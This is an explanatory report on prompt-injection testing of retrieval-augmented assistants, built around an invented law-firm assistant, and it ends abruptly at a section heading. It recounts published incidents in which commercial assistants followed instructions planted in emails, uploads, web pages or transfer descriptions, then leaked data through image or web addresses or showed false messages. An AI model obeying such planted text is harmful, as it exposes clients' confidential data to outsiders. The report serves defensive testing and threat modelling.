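# Prompt injection testing of RAG systems that ingest sensitive documents: test design, sign-off and residual risk

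## How documents reach the model and why their text can act as instructions

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a user's question and gives their text to a language model along with the question. A language model by itself can draw only on its training data, which will not include a company's contracts or last week's letters. With RAG, the company puts those documents in a store that the system searches, and the model writes its answer from the ones retrieved. To change what the system can answer, the company changes the documents and does not have to retrain the model.

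The design also gives whoever writes the documents a way to influence the model. Retrieved text arrives in the same input as the developer's instructions, and if some of it reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It matters most when the store holds both documents written by outsiders and documents they must not see.

The example assistant is an invented tool that answers questions for lawyers at a fictional law firm. It draws on a corpus, meaning all the documents the system can retrieve, which here number 200,000. The firm restricts some of them by case, so that only the lawyers on a case have an entitlement to its papers (an entitlement is a user's right to see a particular document). Other documents came from outside: letters from opposing solicitors, experts' reports, and emails from anyone who had the address. The assistant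 can show links in its answers and draft emails. The setting is realistic enough. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) lists law, healthcare and finance among the privacy-sensitive fields where language models remain hard to deploy.

### From document to answer

The name and basic design of RAG come from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and indexed them so that a program could search them by meaning. For each question, the system retrieved the handful of passages that matched best and gave them to a text generator, joining each passage and the question end to end. Because Wikipedia is public, the system didn't need to check who was allowed to read each passage, so a law firm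 that uses the design has to add that check.

RAG systems still work in the two phases that Palanisamy and colleagues describe. They index documents ahead of time and answer questions when users ask them.

To build its index, the example assistant collects files from case folders, mailboxes and uploads, and a parser extracts their text. A parser generally reads the characters in a file and ignores how they look on the page, so white text on a white background can come through like any other sentence. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, also found that instructions invisible to a reader of a web page still reached the model in Microsoft Edge's chat sidebar and affected it.

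The system then splits the text into passages. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes passage length as a compromise, since long passages blur their main point and short ones break up the sense. Splitting can also weaken security, because the letterhead that shows who sent a document, or the line that marks it confidential, may end up in a different passage from the relevant paragraph. Unless the system stores the sender and restrictions with every passage, that information is lost before anyone searches.

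Next, a trained model computes an embedding for each passage. An embedding is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores the embeddings in a database built to search by similarity.

When a lawyer types a question, the system computes an embedding for the question as well and looks for the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when one pictures each as an arrow. For a question q and a passage d,

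cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

where q · d means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. With only two numbers per text, a question at (3, 4) would score 0.96 against a passage at (4, 3) and 0 against a passage at (4, −3). Real embeddings run to hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same. The system keeps the K passages with the highest scores, where K is a number the developers choose (Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 and 10). Many systems then run a second model, a reranker, to put the candidates in a finer order.

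That formula does not depend on who wrote the passage or who is asking. An opposing solicitor's letter about a filing deadline and the firm's own confidential memo about it both score well against a question about that deadline. If the firm wants to withhold passages from lawyers who aren't entitled to see them, it needs a separate component to do so.

The system now assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer: the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages. Space is limited, so the system cuts some passages short or drops them. Palanisamy and colleagues consider context assembly a critical weak point that researchers have not explored enough. The model then generates its answer from the context.

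The application may then display the answer, with links the lawyer can click, or pass part of it to a tool, such as the one that drafts emails. Links, images that load from outside servers, emails and tool calls are all exit routes, meaning ways that data can leave the system. Some newer designs also let the model decide to search again before it answers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these "agentic" systems, points out that every extra search is another chance to pick up hostile text, which can then alter the model's plans and tool use as well as its wording.

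### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained a different instruction. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He attributed the problem to developers joining their own instructions and the user's text into one string. Willison (2025) later credited the term to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had used it four months before him.

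Goodside's demonstration was a direct injection, in which the user supplies the hostile text. In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content the model reads, and the user may be innocent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate has never used the system and the recruiter has typed nothing unusual, but the hidden text still works as an instruction because, according to David C, current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data.

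Greshake and colleagues described and named the indirect form in February 2023. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker typed the prompt. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. They also listed the ways hostile text gets in. An attacker can leave it in a source for a search to retrieve, send it directly, for instance by email, or trick users into pasting it in, which does not fit neatly into either the direct or the indirect category. For a tester, who wrote the text is probably a better guide than how it arrived. The example assistant is open to all of these routes. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported on real phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants.

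The indirect form deserves most of the attention in a RAG system. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives several reasons. A filter that inspects only the user's message misses hostile text in a retrieved document. The model often treats retrieved passages as trustworthy because they come from the system's own search. One document can also affect every user whose question retrieves it, perhaps long after the attacker submitted it.

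Mu and colleagues set out two conditions for an attack through the corpus. The search must rank the hostile passage high enough to retrieve it, and the passage must then change what the model produces. They are mainly concerned with false facts that lead to wrong answers, but a planted instruction (text that an attacker, or a tester acting as one, puts in a document so that the model will obey it) has to meet the same two conditions. *SoK* cites a result in which five crafted documents were enough to make RAG systems give the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. That figure is for steering answers and is not a leak rate. Still, the first condition looks easy to meet at a law firm, because an opposing solicitor who writes about a live case can be fairly sure that somebody will ask the assistant about it.

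### Two problems that meet in the context

Untrusted text may act as instructions, which threatens the integrity of what the system does. Sensitive text may also reach someone who should not have it, which is a separate problem of confidentiality. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two apart in sorting 135 works on the subject. It defines protected knowledge as content that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what a disclosure policy permits. Disclosure means either releasing or reconstructing the content beyond those limits. By that definition, a close paraphrase of a confidential memo is a leak, even if no sentence of the memo appears.

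The two problems also top the best-known list of risks for this kind of software, which OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranked first and the disclosure of sensitive information second. Prompt injection's rank reflects practitioners' judgement more than recorded incidents, by which it would have missed the top ten.

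Disclosure and prompt injection can each happen without the other. Suppose a lawyer asks the example assistant an ordinary question and the search returns a memo from a case she isn't allowed to access. A faulty entitlement check has disclosed the memo without any attacker being involved. Or suppose an expert's report contains a planted instruction that makes the assistant summarise the report too favourably, without leaking anything.

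The worse case needs both a confidential document and a planted instruction. A lawyer asks where settlement talks stand in her own case. The search returns the firm's memo on the lowest offer its client would take, and a letter from the other side that contains such an instruction. Both passages enter the same context, and the model follows the instruction and puts the figure from the memo into a link or a draft email that leads outside the firm. Every entitlement check gave the right result, since the lawyer may read both documents. The person who wrote the letter has no right to the memo, but the system never checked their entitlement because they never logged in.

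### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* named this pattern in 1988 and described a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) permission to write files in a system directory, so that it could keep usage statistics there. The compiler also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

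A confused deputy is a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges induces to act for them. Hardy argued that the compiler failed because it "serves two masters". It held some authority from the operators and some from the user, and had no way to indicate which it was using when it opened a file. He noted that the code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the operators added the licence.

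Hardy's idea fits the example assistant well, but the assistant's case is worse because the culprit in Hardy's example was at least using the compiler. Here the user is a lawyer acting in good faith, and the instruction comes from a letter-writer. The assistant works with the lawyer's right to read case papers and the firm's power to send things out, and the letter-writer has neither. Borrowing Hardy's term, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that engineers can repair the classical kind, but can only make a language model's confusion less likely and less harmful.

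### Why the model alone is the wrong thing to test

Hardy's remark about the licence applies here too. Connecting the law firm's assistant to an email tool does not change the model, and any test of the model alone would give the same result, but a planted instruction can now do much more. David C writes that once a system calls tools based on a model's output, the impact of prompt injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Willison accordingly defines prompt injection as an attack on applications built on top of language models.

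Testing the model alone can show how often it follows a planted instruction given to it directly, but not whether the parser would have kept the hidden text, whether the search would have returned that passage, or which confidential passages would have appeared beside it. Xu and colleagues point out that training a model to behave well or screening for injected prompts can reduce the harm once hostile text arrives, but neither alone stops an attacker from corrupting the corpus, manipulating the search or extracting private content. Of the 64 attack studies in their survey, 42 deal mainly with attacks on stored content before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 defence studies deal mainly with that stage.

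Mu and colleagues warn that a compromise at any single link in the chain can bring down the security of the whole system. This doesn't always happen, and a large part of testing is finding out whether it would. If the example assistant could neither show links nor draft emails, a planted instruction might still spoil an answer, but it would be much harder for an attacker to use it to extract a memo. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises developers to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. Those limits have to hold when earlier controls fail, and only a test of the assembled system, with its real permissions and exit routes, can check whether they do.

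One such test is also not enough. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to test their AI "flows", including for indirect injection, as part of ongoing assurance. The law firm needs this ongoing testing because outsiders add to its corpus every time they write in.

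## What published incidents show about leaks through retrieved documents

Security researchers have made several commercial assistants leak private data by planting text where the assistants would read it. Five cases disclosed in 2025 and 2026 cover most of the routes that matter for a system like the law firm's, although one caused harm without leaking anything. For each case, a tester needs to know who could write the hostile text, how it reached the context, what the model did, how any data left and what the vendor changed. Most public accounts come from the companies that found the flaws, which also sell security products, so it helps to compare those accounts with vendors' advisories and any entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

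### One email to a Copilot user

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract internal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing one employee. Copilot uses an organisation's emails and files to answer questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the flaw, which became known by that name, from Aim's publications. The attacker had no account and could not query Copilot. They only needed to get an ordinary-looking email delivered and wait for the employee to ask a question that made Copilot retrieve it.

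The email was then in the same context as internal material. Copilot followed the planted instruction and put sensitive details into the web address of an image. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, and that request sent the details out. Copilot's answer did not mention the email, so the employee would at most have noticed what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft had safeguards at three points along this path, and all failed. A classifier that looks for planted instructions passed the email because it read like a normal business request. A filter that removes external links from answers missed one way of writing them. Copilot's interface could load content only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. A tester who tried an unapproved site would have seen it correctly blocked.

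Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 that required no action from customers. Reddy and Gujral also report later changes that strip some links and images from external content, and new options for customers to exclude outside communications from Copilot in some contexts.

GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces the official record, CVE-2025-32711. In one sentence, Microsoft confirms that an unauthorised attacker could disclose information over a network, but does not explain how. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The scores differ mainly because Microsoft judged that the damage reached beyond Copilot itself, and the database's analysts disagreed. It is hard to say who is right, because Copilot had permission to read the mailbox.

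*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that both scores treat the attack as needing no privileges and no user interaction. Researchers call such attacks "zero-click" because the employee never has to click on anything, but the employee does have to ask Copilot something. A test of a zero-click attack therefore still needs a realistic user asking realistic questions.

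Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system. That claim seems too strong, since Microsoft reported no known use of the attack against customers. On the day of disclosure, Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

### Assistants that open web addresses

EchoLeak depended on the employee's software loading an image. In three cases from 2026, the assistant had a tool for opening web pages and leaked the data by including it in the address it requested.

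PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo, an assistant that works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks as "tickets", and Confluence, which stores shared documents. In the demonstration, a user uploaded a guide containing a hidden instruction and asked Rovo to organise their tickets. Rovo searched both products and, without asking for approval, opened the attacker's web address with the contents of tickets and documents attached. A user who reopened the chat later would have seen only some suggested changes to tickets. According to PromptArmor, the instruction could also have come from an outsider's support ticket, a web page or a connected service.

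The attack worked even when administrators had switched off web search in Rovo for their whole organisation, because the setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left in place the tool that opens search results. This is perhaps the most useful detail for a tester, because an administrator reading the settings page would reasonably have concluded that the setting blocked this route for leaking data. PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May 2026 and received a case number and thanks. More than two months and several reminders later, it had heard nothing else and Rovo was still vulnerable, so it published its findings.

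The case of Grok, xAI's chatbot, is similar, except that there was no document store to steal from. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (Adversa AI, 2026) reports that anyone able to publish a web page could plant an instruction that reached the model when a user asked Grok to summarise the page. Adversa disguised the instruction so that input filters could not read it. Grok then opened a web address containing the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and every prompt they had typed in the conversation. At a law firm, the prompts alone could give a lot away. For example, a lawyer's questions about the cost of abandoning a claim could suggest to an opponent that the client was considering it.

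Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, did not answer two follow-ups in August, and had not fixed the flaw by 19 August. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) gives much the same account, but it is based on Adversa's findings, so it isn't independent confirmation. The part about Google's Gemini concerns direct injection.

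Two days before Adversa's report, Varonis published *CoSnitch* (2026), which describes two attacks on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. In the first, a logged-in user opened a crafted link, and Copilot ran the attacker's request as if the user had typed it. Copilot could then read email, files and calendar entries from connected accounts and send them out by fetching a web address. In one test it retrieved an email with a password in it. In the second attack, the user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, and text on the page made Copilot write the attacker's instruction into its memory, the stored notes that it consults in later conversations. The instruction stayed there until the user found and deleted it, even if they changed their password.

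The published theft used the link, and the web page was shown altering memory. Varonis argues that a poisoned memory could lead to theft later, which is presumably true, but it did not demonstrate a leak through retrieved content.

Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026. The flaw appears to be CVE-2026-24301, and Microsoft's advisory for that entry, published the same day, names the product as "Copilot Web" (Microsoft, 2026). Lutra Security's *Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists a score of 8.8 and, unlike the EchoLeak record, says that the attack requires user interaction. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) attributes the flaw to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, which conflicts with both Varonis and the advisory.

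The business product had its own flaw that summer. The Next Web reported that an attack Varonis named SearchLeak could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files after one click on a crafted microsoft.com link. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, confirms the disclosure of information but, like the EchoLeak entry, explains little about how it happened. Test designers can learn from official records which product failed and roughly how badly, but they need the discoverers' accounts to learn how the attack worked.

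Leaks can also be hard to detect when the assistant itself opens the attacker's address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool while connected to a Gmail account. A crafted email made the tool search the inbox and send data to an attacker's address, and the researchers reported that it worked every time in repeated controlled tests. Because the request came from the provider's servers, the user's browser and the employer's device monitoring might show no trace of it. A tester who watched only the office network could therefore record a leak as a pass.

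### A false message inside a banking app

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe an attack on the assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They planted an instruction in the description field of a €0.02 transfer to a customer. Anyone able to send the customer money could have done the same. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the description along with the rest of the record.

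In the controlled demonstration, the assistant then showed the customer a fake bank request to reconfirm their identity. The message appeared in the bank's own app and could include real transactions, which would make it much more convincing than an ordinary phishing email. The bank's guardrails missed the instruction because the description looked harmless on its own.

Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, the security company that tested the assistant for bunq. They discussed several remedies with the bank, including passing fewer untrusted fields to the model and restricting links in its answers, and then checked with the bank that its changes had solved the problem. They do not say which remedies bunq adopted.

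The law firm's assistant may also retrieve email subject lines, file names and the titles of calendar invitations, all of which an outsider can write. A test that covers only letters and reports would miss these fields.

### Willison's three conditions

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) gives a short test for the danger of data theft. An attacker can steal data from a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The five cases compare as follows.

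| Case | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to communicate out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Employee's emails and files | Email from an outsider | Image loaded through a permitted Microsoft service |
| Rovo | Tickets and shared documents | Uploaded file; potentially tickets and web pages | Web address opened by Rovo |
| Grok | User's details and conversation | Web page | Web address opened by Grok |
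| Copilot Personal | Connected email, files and calendar | Crafted link; web page | Web address fetched by Copilot |
| bunq | Transactions and account details | Description of a bank transfer | None needed; the customer saw a false message |

EchoLeak, Rovo and Grok fit well. Copilot Personal fits if a link counts as untrusted content, but the attacker's text arrived where the user's question normally goes, so a safeguard that treats only retrieved passages as untrusted would not have checked it.

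The bunq case doesn't fit Willison's three conditions well. The assistant had private data and read untrusted content, but the harm came from what the customer might do after reading a misleading answer. Willison was writing about theft, so the case is only a weak objection to his test. But because of cases like this, a tester can't use the three conditions to decide whether a system needs testing.

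The conditions are more useful for judging what a fix has achieved. Willison lists more than a dozen products with this weakness, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023, and says that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data left. Later responses were slower. EchoLeak took about four months from discovery to fix and Copilot Personal took eight, while Rovo and Grok were still unfixed when the researchers published. Closing one route can also leave another open. PromptArmor found that Rovo would both open web addresses and load images from outside servers, and Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a since-patched flaw in which data left Microsoft 365 Copilot through a preview of HTML, the code used for web pages.

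Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three conditions at once. The law firm would find that difficult because its lawyers want the assistant to read confidential memos and the other side's letters together, and to help them write to people outside the firm.

### A leak without a planted document

A user acting alone can also get retrieved documents out of an assistant. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a red-team exercise, or authorised attack, by the security company Quarkslab on a customer's support assistant before its launch. The assistant refused every direct question about itself. But when the testers asked for its answer in a different format, it returned retrieved documents with their metadata, the details of its tool calls and the output of its safety classifier. The documents included internal procedures for support staff.

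Only one of Willison's conditions clearly applies here, which is that the assistant had access to private data. There was no hostile document for it to read, and it disclosed the data in an ordinary answer to the person who asked. The developers had relied on instructions to the model to withhold internal material, and the surrounding software passed on whatever the model produced.

The example assistant would have the same weakness if it retrieved a restricted memo in response to a trainee's question and relied on the model not to quote it. A test for planted instructions would not find this weakness.

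The testers' first 130 attempts failed, and the 131st produced the first leak. A tester with a budget of 100 attempts would have reported no leaks. To protect the customer, El Yadini shows the attack on a mock health insurer, and warns that this simpler system reproduces how the attack works but not how often it succeeds. It also runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, because Quarkslab did not know which model the customer used. Even so, the exercise is good evidence that this kind of leak can happen in a system close to launch.

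### Demonstrations and criminal use

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and they named no victims. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation of EchoLeak as "none" three days after public disclosure. Varonis had seen no evidence that anyone had used its attack on Copilot Personal.

A report of no known exploitation is more reassuring when it comes from someone who could have detected an attack. Microsoft's report on EchoLeak has some weight because the company runs Copilot on its own servers and could at least look for signs of exploitation. A customer would have had much less evidence to check. Rovo's chat history looked normal after the attack, and ShadowLeak's traffic never passed through the customer's machines.

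The best evidence about real attackers concerns text on the public web. In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages, for well-known injection phrases. Google used its Gemini model to classify the matches, then had people review the results. Many early matches were articles about prompt injection. The real planted instructions were mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A few were attempts to steal data or delete files, which Google considered crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it is hard to tell how large the increase was without the underlying counts.

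Google acknowledges that its method misses most social media and could miss unusual wording. The gap is wider for a law firm, because the EchoLeak email and the bunq transfer used private channels and were written to look ordinary. A search of public pages for familiar phrases would have found neither, so a low count of injections on the web is little reassurance about the firm's inbox.

Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, reported a smaller search by the security company Forcepoint, also in April 2026. He found ten instructions on live websites, including attempts to obtain an API key (a password that software uses), send $5,000 through PayPal, divert donations and delete files. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using indirect injection, and that templates shared between sites suggest organised tooling. His examples support a weaker claim, because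 he identifies no AI system that obeyed and nobody who lost money, and at least two of the ten ask for nonsense that reads like a joke. Google attributed similar material mostly to individual site owners running experiments or pranks, which seems the safer explanation for most of Sewani's examples too. The PayPal instruction is harder to explain that way because it includes an exact sum and a payment link.

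Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also reports web-based injection in the wild, and Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for it. The phishing emails that Mascellino described are closer to the law firm's situation because they arrive by the same route as EchoLeak. People are clearly planting instructions, and some of them want to steal. But neither Google nor Sewani documents a criminal getting a confidential file out of a RAG system, and the researchers' demonstrations are not evidence that one has.

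### What a tester has to cover

For the law firm, the known cases are reason enough to test these entry points:

- Emails from strangers, including ones that no employee has opened or answered.
- Files that a lawyer uploads in good faith, such as an expert's report or a guide found online.
- Short fields that outsiders can fill in, such as subject lines, file names and payment references.
- Web pages and connected services, if the assistant can read them.
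- Links that open the assistant with a request already entered.
- Stored memory, which may hold an instruction from a page or document that the firm has since deleted.
- The logged-in user's own question, with no planted document anywhere in the corpus.

The exit routes need the same treatment:

- Links in an answer, which leak data when someone clicks on them.
- Images and previews that load without a click.
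- Web addresses that the assistant opens, with web search switched on and again with it switched off. The tester should control the receiving server, because the firm's own network logs may not show the request.
- Services that the firm already trusts, in case one of them will pass a request on to an outside address.
- Draft emails and other tool calls. None of the five cases relied on an outgoing email, but the example assistant can draft one, and a busy lawyer may send it without reading it closely.
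- The answer itself, which may show a document to someone with no entitlement to it or give a false statement to someone who will act on it.

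## Scoping the test and building a safe copy of the system

The other side's letters are supposed to reach the lawyers on a case, and the firm's memos are supposed to inform their answers, so a tester can't count every movement of text from an entry point to an exit route as a failure. To decide which movements are wrong, the firm needs a threat model, a written account of who can add text to the system, who can read from it, what they must not obtain and how data could leave. It then needs somewhere to run the test without putting clients' papers at risk.

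### Five public guides

The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), is the closest match to the law firm's problem. AISI revised the guide to version 1.10 in March 2025 after a red-team exercise on a RAG system. The guide has fifteen steps, from deciding to run a test to following up after repairs.

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends testing for indirect injection by mapping the outside sources the application reads, planting a few harmless-looking documents in them, and asking ordinary questions that cause the application to read those documents.

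OWASP has two relevant guides. The older is the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). On its release, OWASP (2025) described a risk-based method that covers flaws in the model, prompt injection and problems in how the system fits together. The other is the *AI Testing Guide*, which OWASP lists as an incubator project. The fifth guide is the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115), which NIST, the US standards agency, published in September 2008.

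| Guide | Most useful to the law firm for | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AISI Japan, version 1.10 | Threat modelling, with a worked RAG example | The example defers the scenario about mismatched access rights |
| IMDA, version 1.0 | Test data, canary strings and steps for indirect injection | IMDA says that its advice on indirect injection should inform security testing, not replace it |
| OWASP, *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, version 1.0 | Setting the scope by risk | It came out before researchers disclosed any of the five incidents described above |
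| OWASP, *AI Testing Guide* | A catalogue of individual tests | Indirect injection and data leaks are separate tests, and the firm's worst case combines them |
| NIST, SP 800-115 | Rules for the test and the choice between live and test systems | NIST wrote it long before systems of this kind existed |

The firm could reasonably take its process from AISI Japan, its test data from IMDA and its paperwork from NIST. Security companies also publish test lists, but these are more useful for ideas than as standards. In a case study included by IMDA, the testing company Vulcan found that an internal chatbot's safeguards could work in English and fail in Chinese. One vendor's result on one customer's system can't show how common this is, but a law firm that receives letters in other languages has good reason to test in them.

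### Writing the threat model

AISI Japan advises testers to get diagrams of the system and its network first, then trace how information moves between the model and everything connected to it. It also recommends that people who know the business help write the risk scenarios. At a law firm, for example, a security specialist may not realise that leaking a note of the client's lowest offer would do far more damage than leaking the signed contract in the same folder.

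For each source, the firm should record everyone whose writing can end up there, which is usually more people than have permission to save files. Only lawyers can save to the example assistant's case folders, but many of the letters they save came from the other side. The mailboxes and uploads also contain text written by outsiders.

IMDA divides sensitive data into material that belongs to the application's purpose, such as client records and contracts, and technical details, such as credentials and the developer's instructions. The Grok case suggests adding users' questions to the list of assets. IMDA also notes that sensitivity depends on the audience, since a bank's internal chatbot may show employees account balances that a public chatbot must never reveal. The firm therefore has to specify who may see each document rather than just label it "sensitive".

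The known routes by which data can leave are the answer on the screen, links in that answer and draft emails. The firm should also test whether the assistant's interface loads images or previews, because the Rovo case showed that a settings page can be misleading.

The table below does this for two cases. A "yes" in the last three columns means that the person may see the document.

| Person | Text they can get into the corpus | Has an account | Memo, case A | Other side's letter, case A | Memo, case B |
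|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer on case A | Memos, emails, uploads | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lawyer on case B | Memos, emails, uploads | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Trainee on neither case | Emails, uploads | Yes | No | No | No |
| Opposing solicitor, case A | Letters, emails | No | No | Yes, as its author | No |
| Stranger | Emails | No | No | No | No |

The last two people belong here because they can write to the corpus and might receive any data that leaves the system through a link or an email. An ordinary list of permissions would omit them because they can't log in.

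Each possible attack involves someone who writes the planted text, someone who asks the question and a document at risk. With five writers, three people who can ask questions and three documents, there are 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 combinations. They can be sorted by who is entitled to the document:

- In 30 combinations, the person asking has no right to the document. There are six such pairs of person and document, and any of the five writers might plant text that helps to expose it. The firm should also test the six pairs with no planted text at all, because a faulty entitlement check can leak a document by itself.
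- In 11 combinations, the person asking may see the document but the writer may not. The settlement-memo leak described earlier is of this kind, and a perfect entitlement check would not prevent it.
- In 4 combinations, both people may already see the document, so passing it between them discloses nothing. The firm can leave these out of its tests for leaks. It might still test whether the opposing solicitor's letter can distort the assistant's summary of the case.

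That leaves 41 combinations with planted text, in 17 of which an outsider writes the text. Those 17 and the six pairs without planted text are a sensible place to start, but the firm shouldn't drop the other 24. The possible attackers in AISI Japan's worked example include employees who want wider access, unhappy staff about to leave, and managers curious about other departments. A law firm may also have lawyers whom it must keep away from a case because they once acted for the other side.

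Testing the 17 combinations with each of four entry points and three exit routes takes 204 cases before any repeats, so the firm has to choose among them, as a later section explains. NIST advises covering both the most likely attacks and the most damaging ones.

In AISI Japan's method for setting priorities, the team rates an attack's feasibility and its impact from 1 to 3 and adds the two numbers. A total of 5 or 6 is high and requires action on the current system, 3 or 4 is medium and may wait until the system is next replaced, and 2 needs no action. Direct leakage of confidential information scores 3 for impact. An attack scores 3 for feasibility if someone without special knowledge can reuse a known technique, and 1 if it takes advanced expertise or a new technique.

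This works badly for rare, serious attacks. An attack like EchoLeak would probably have scored 3 + 1 = 4 before its discoverers published it, so testing for it could have waited. After publication, its feasibility rating would rise even though the system had not changed. AISI Japan says that its formula is only an example. The law firm could use it to decide what to test first, but I would still test every combination that ends with the other side getting a settlement memo, even if its feasibility score is low.

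The threat model should also include what the attacker knows. In NIST's outsider scenarios, the tester starts with almost no information about the target and researches it from public sources. An opposing solicitor may know little about the assistant but a great deal about the case, including names, deadlines and the questions the firm's lawyers are probably asking this week. A tester playing this attacker needs the same knowledge, or the planted letter will be less likely to come up in a search than a real solicitor's letter.

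### From aims to testable statements

"The assistant must keep client information confidential" is a reasonable aim, but two testers could watch the same answer and disagree about whether it passed. A testable statement names the writer, the reader, the asset and the event that would count as a failure. For the example assistant, the firm might write:

1. No user receives the content of a passage that they are not entitled to see, whatever they ask.
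2. Text from an outside party never causes a restricted passage to reach a user without entitlement to it.
3. Text from an outside party never causes content from the corpus to appear in a link, an image address or any other request to an outside server.
4. Text in a document never adds a recipient to a draft email, or adds material that the user did not ask for.
5. Text from an outside party never changes what the assistant reports about a different document.
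6. A lawyer on a case can still get an accurate answer from that case's papers.

The sixth statement is needed because an assistant that refused every question would pass the other five. For this reason, IMDA recommends testing a small set of legitimate requests alongside the attacks, including requests for sensitive information that the user needs and is allowed to have.

The firm still needs to settle some of the wording before the test begins. "Receives the content" should cover a close paraphrase, in line with Xu and colleagues' definition of disclosure. The firm must also decide what to do when a restricted passage enters the context but the answer doesn't mention it. The user has learned nothing, so the first statement holds, but the entitlement check has failed and a slightly different question might expose the passage. The tester should record this as a separate kind of failure. IMDA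 makes a related distinction between an application that leaks data and one that agrees to a request for data but gets the details wrong.

AISI Japan also lets a team choose how firmly to establish that an attack works. The team can point out that the attack might be possible, gather evidence that it would probably work, or show that it does. For statement 3, pointing out that the assistant can show links takes little effort and might be enough to justify a repair. To find out whether the existing safeguards stop the attack, the tester has to attempt it and see whether the data arrives.

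The requirement should use the word "never" because the firm does not want to permit occasional leaks. However, no number of passed tests can prove that the system meets this requirement, because a single leak would show that it does not. AISI Japan warns that real attackers may succeed even if every attack in an exercise failed. It also notes that a language model may respond differently to the same input, so the team should set the success criteria and the number of repetitions in advance.

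### A copy without the secrets

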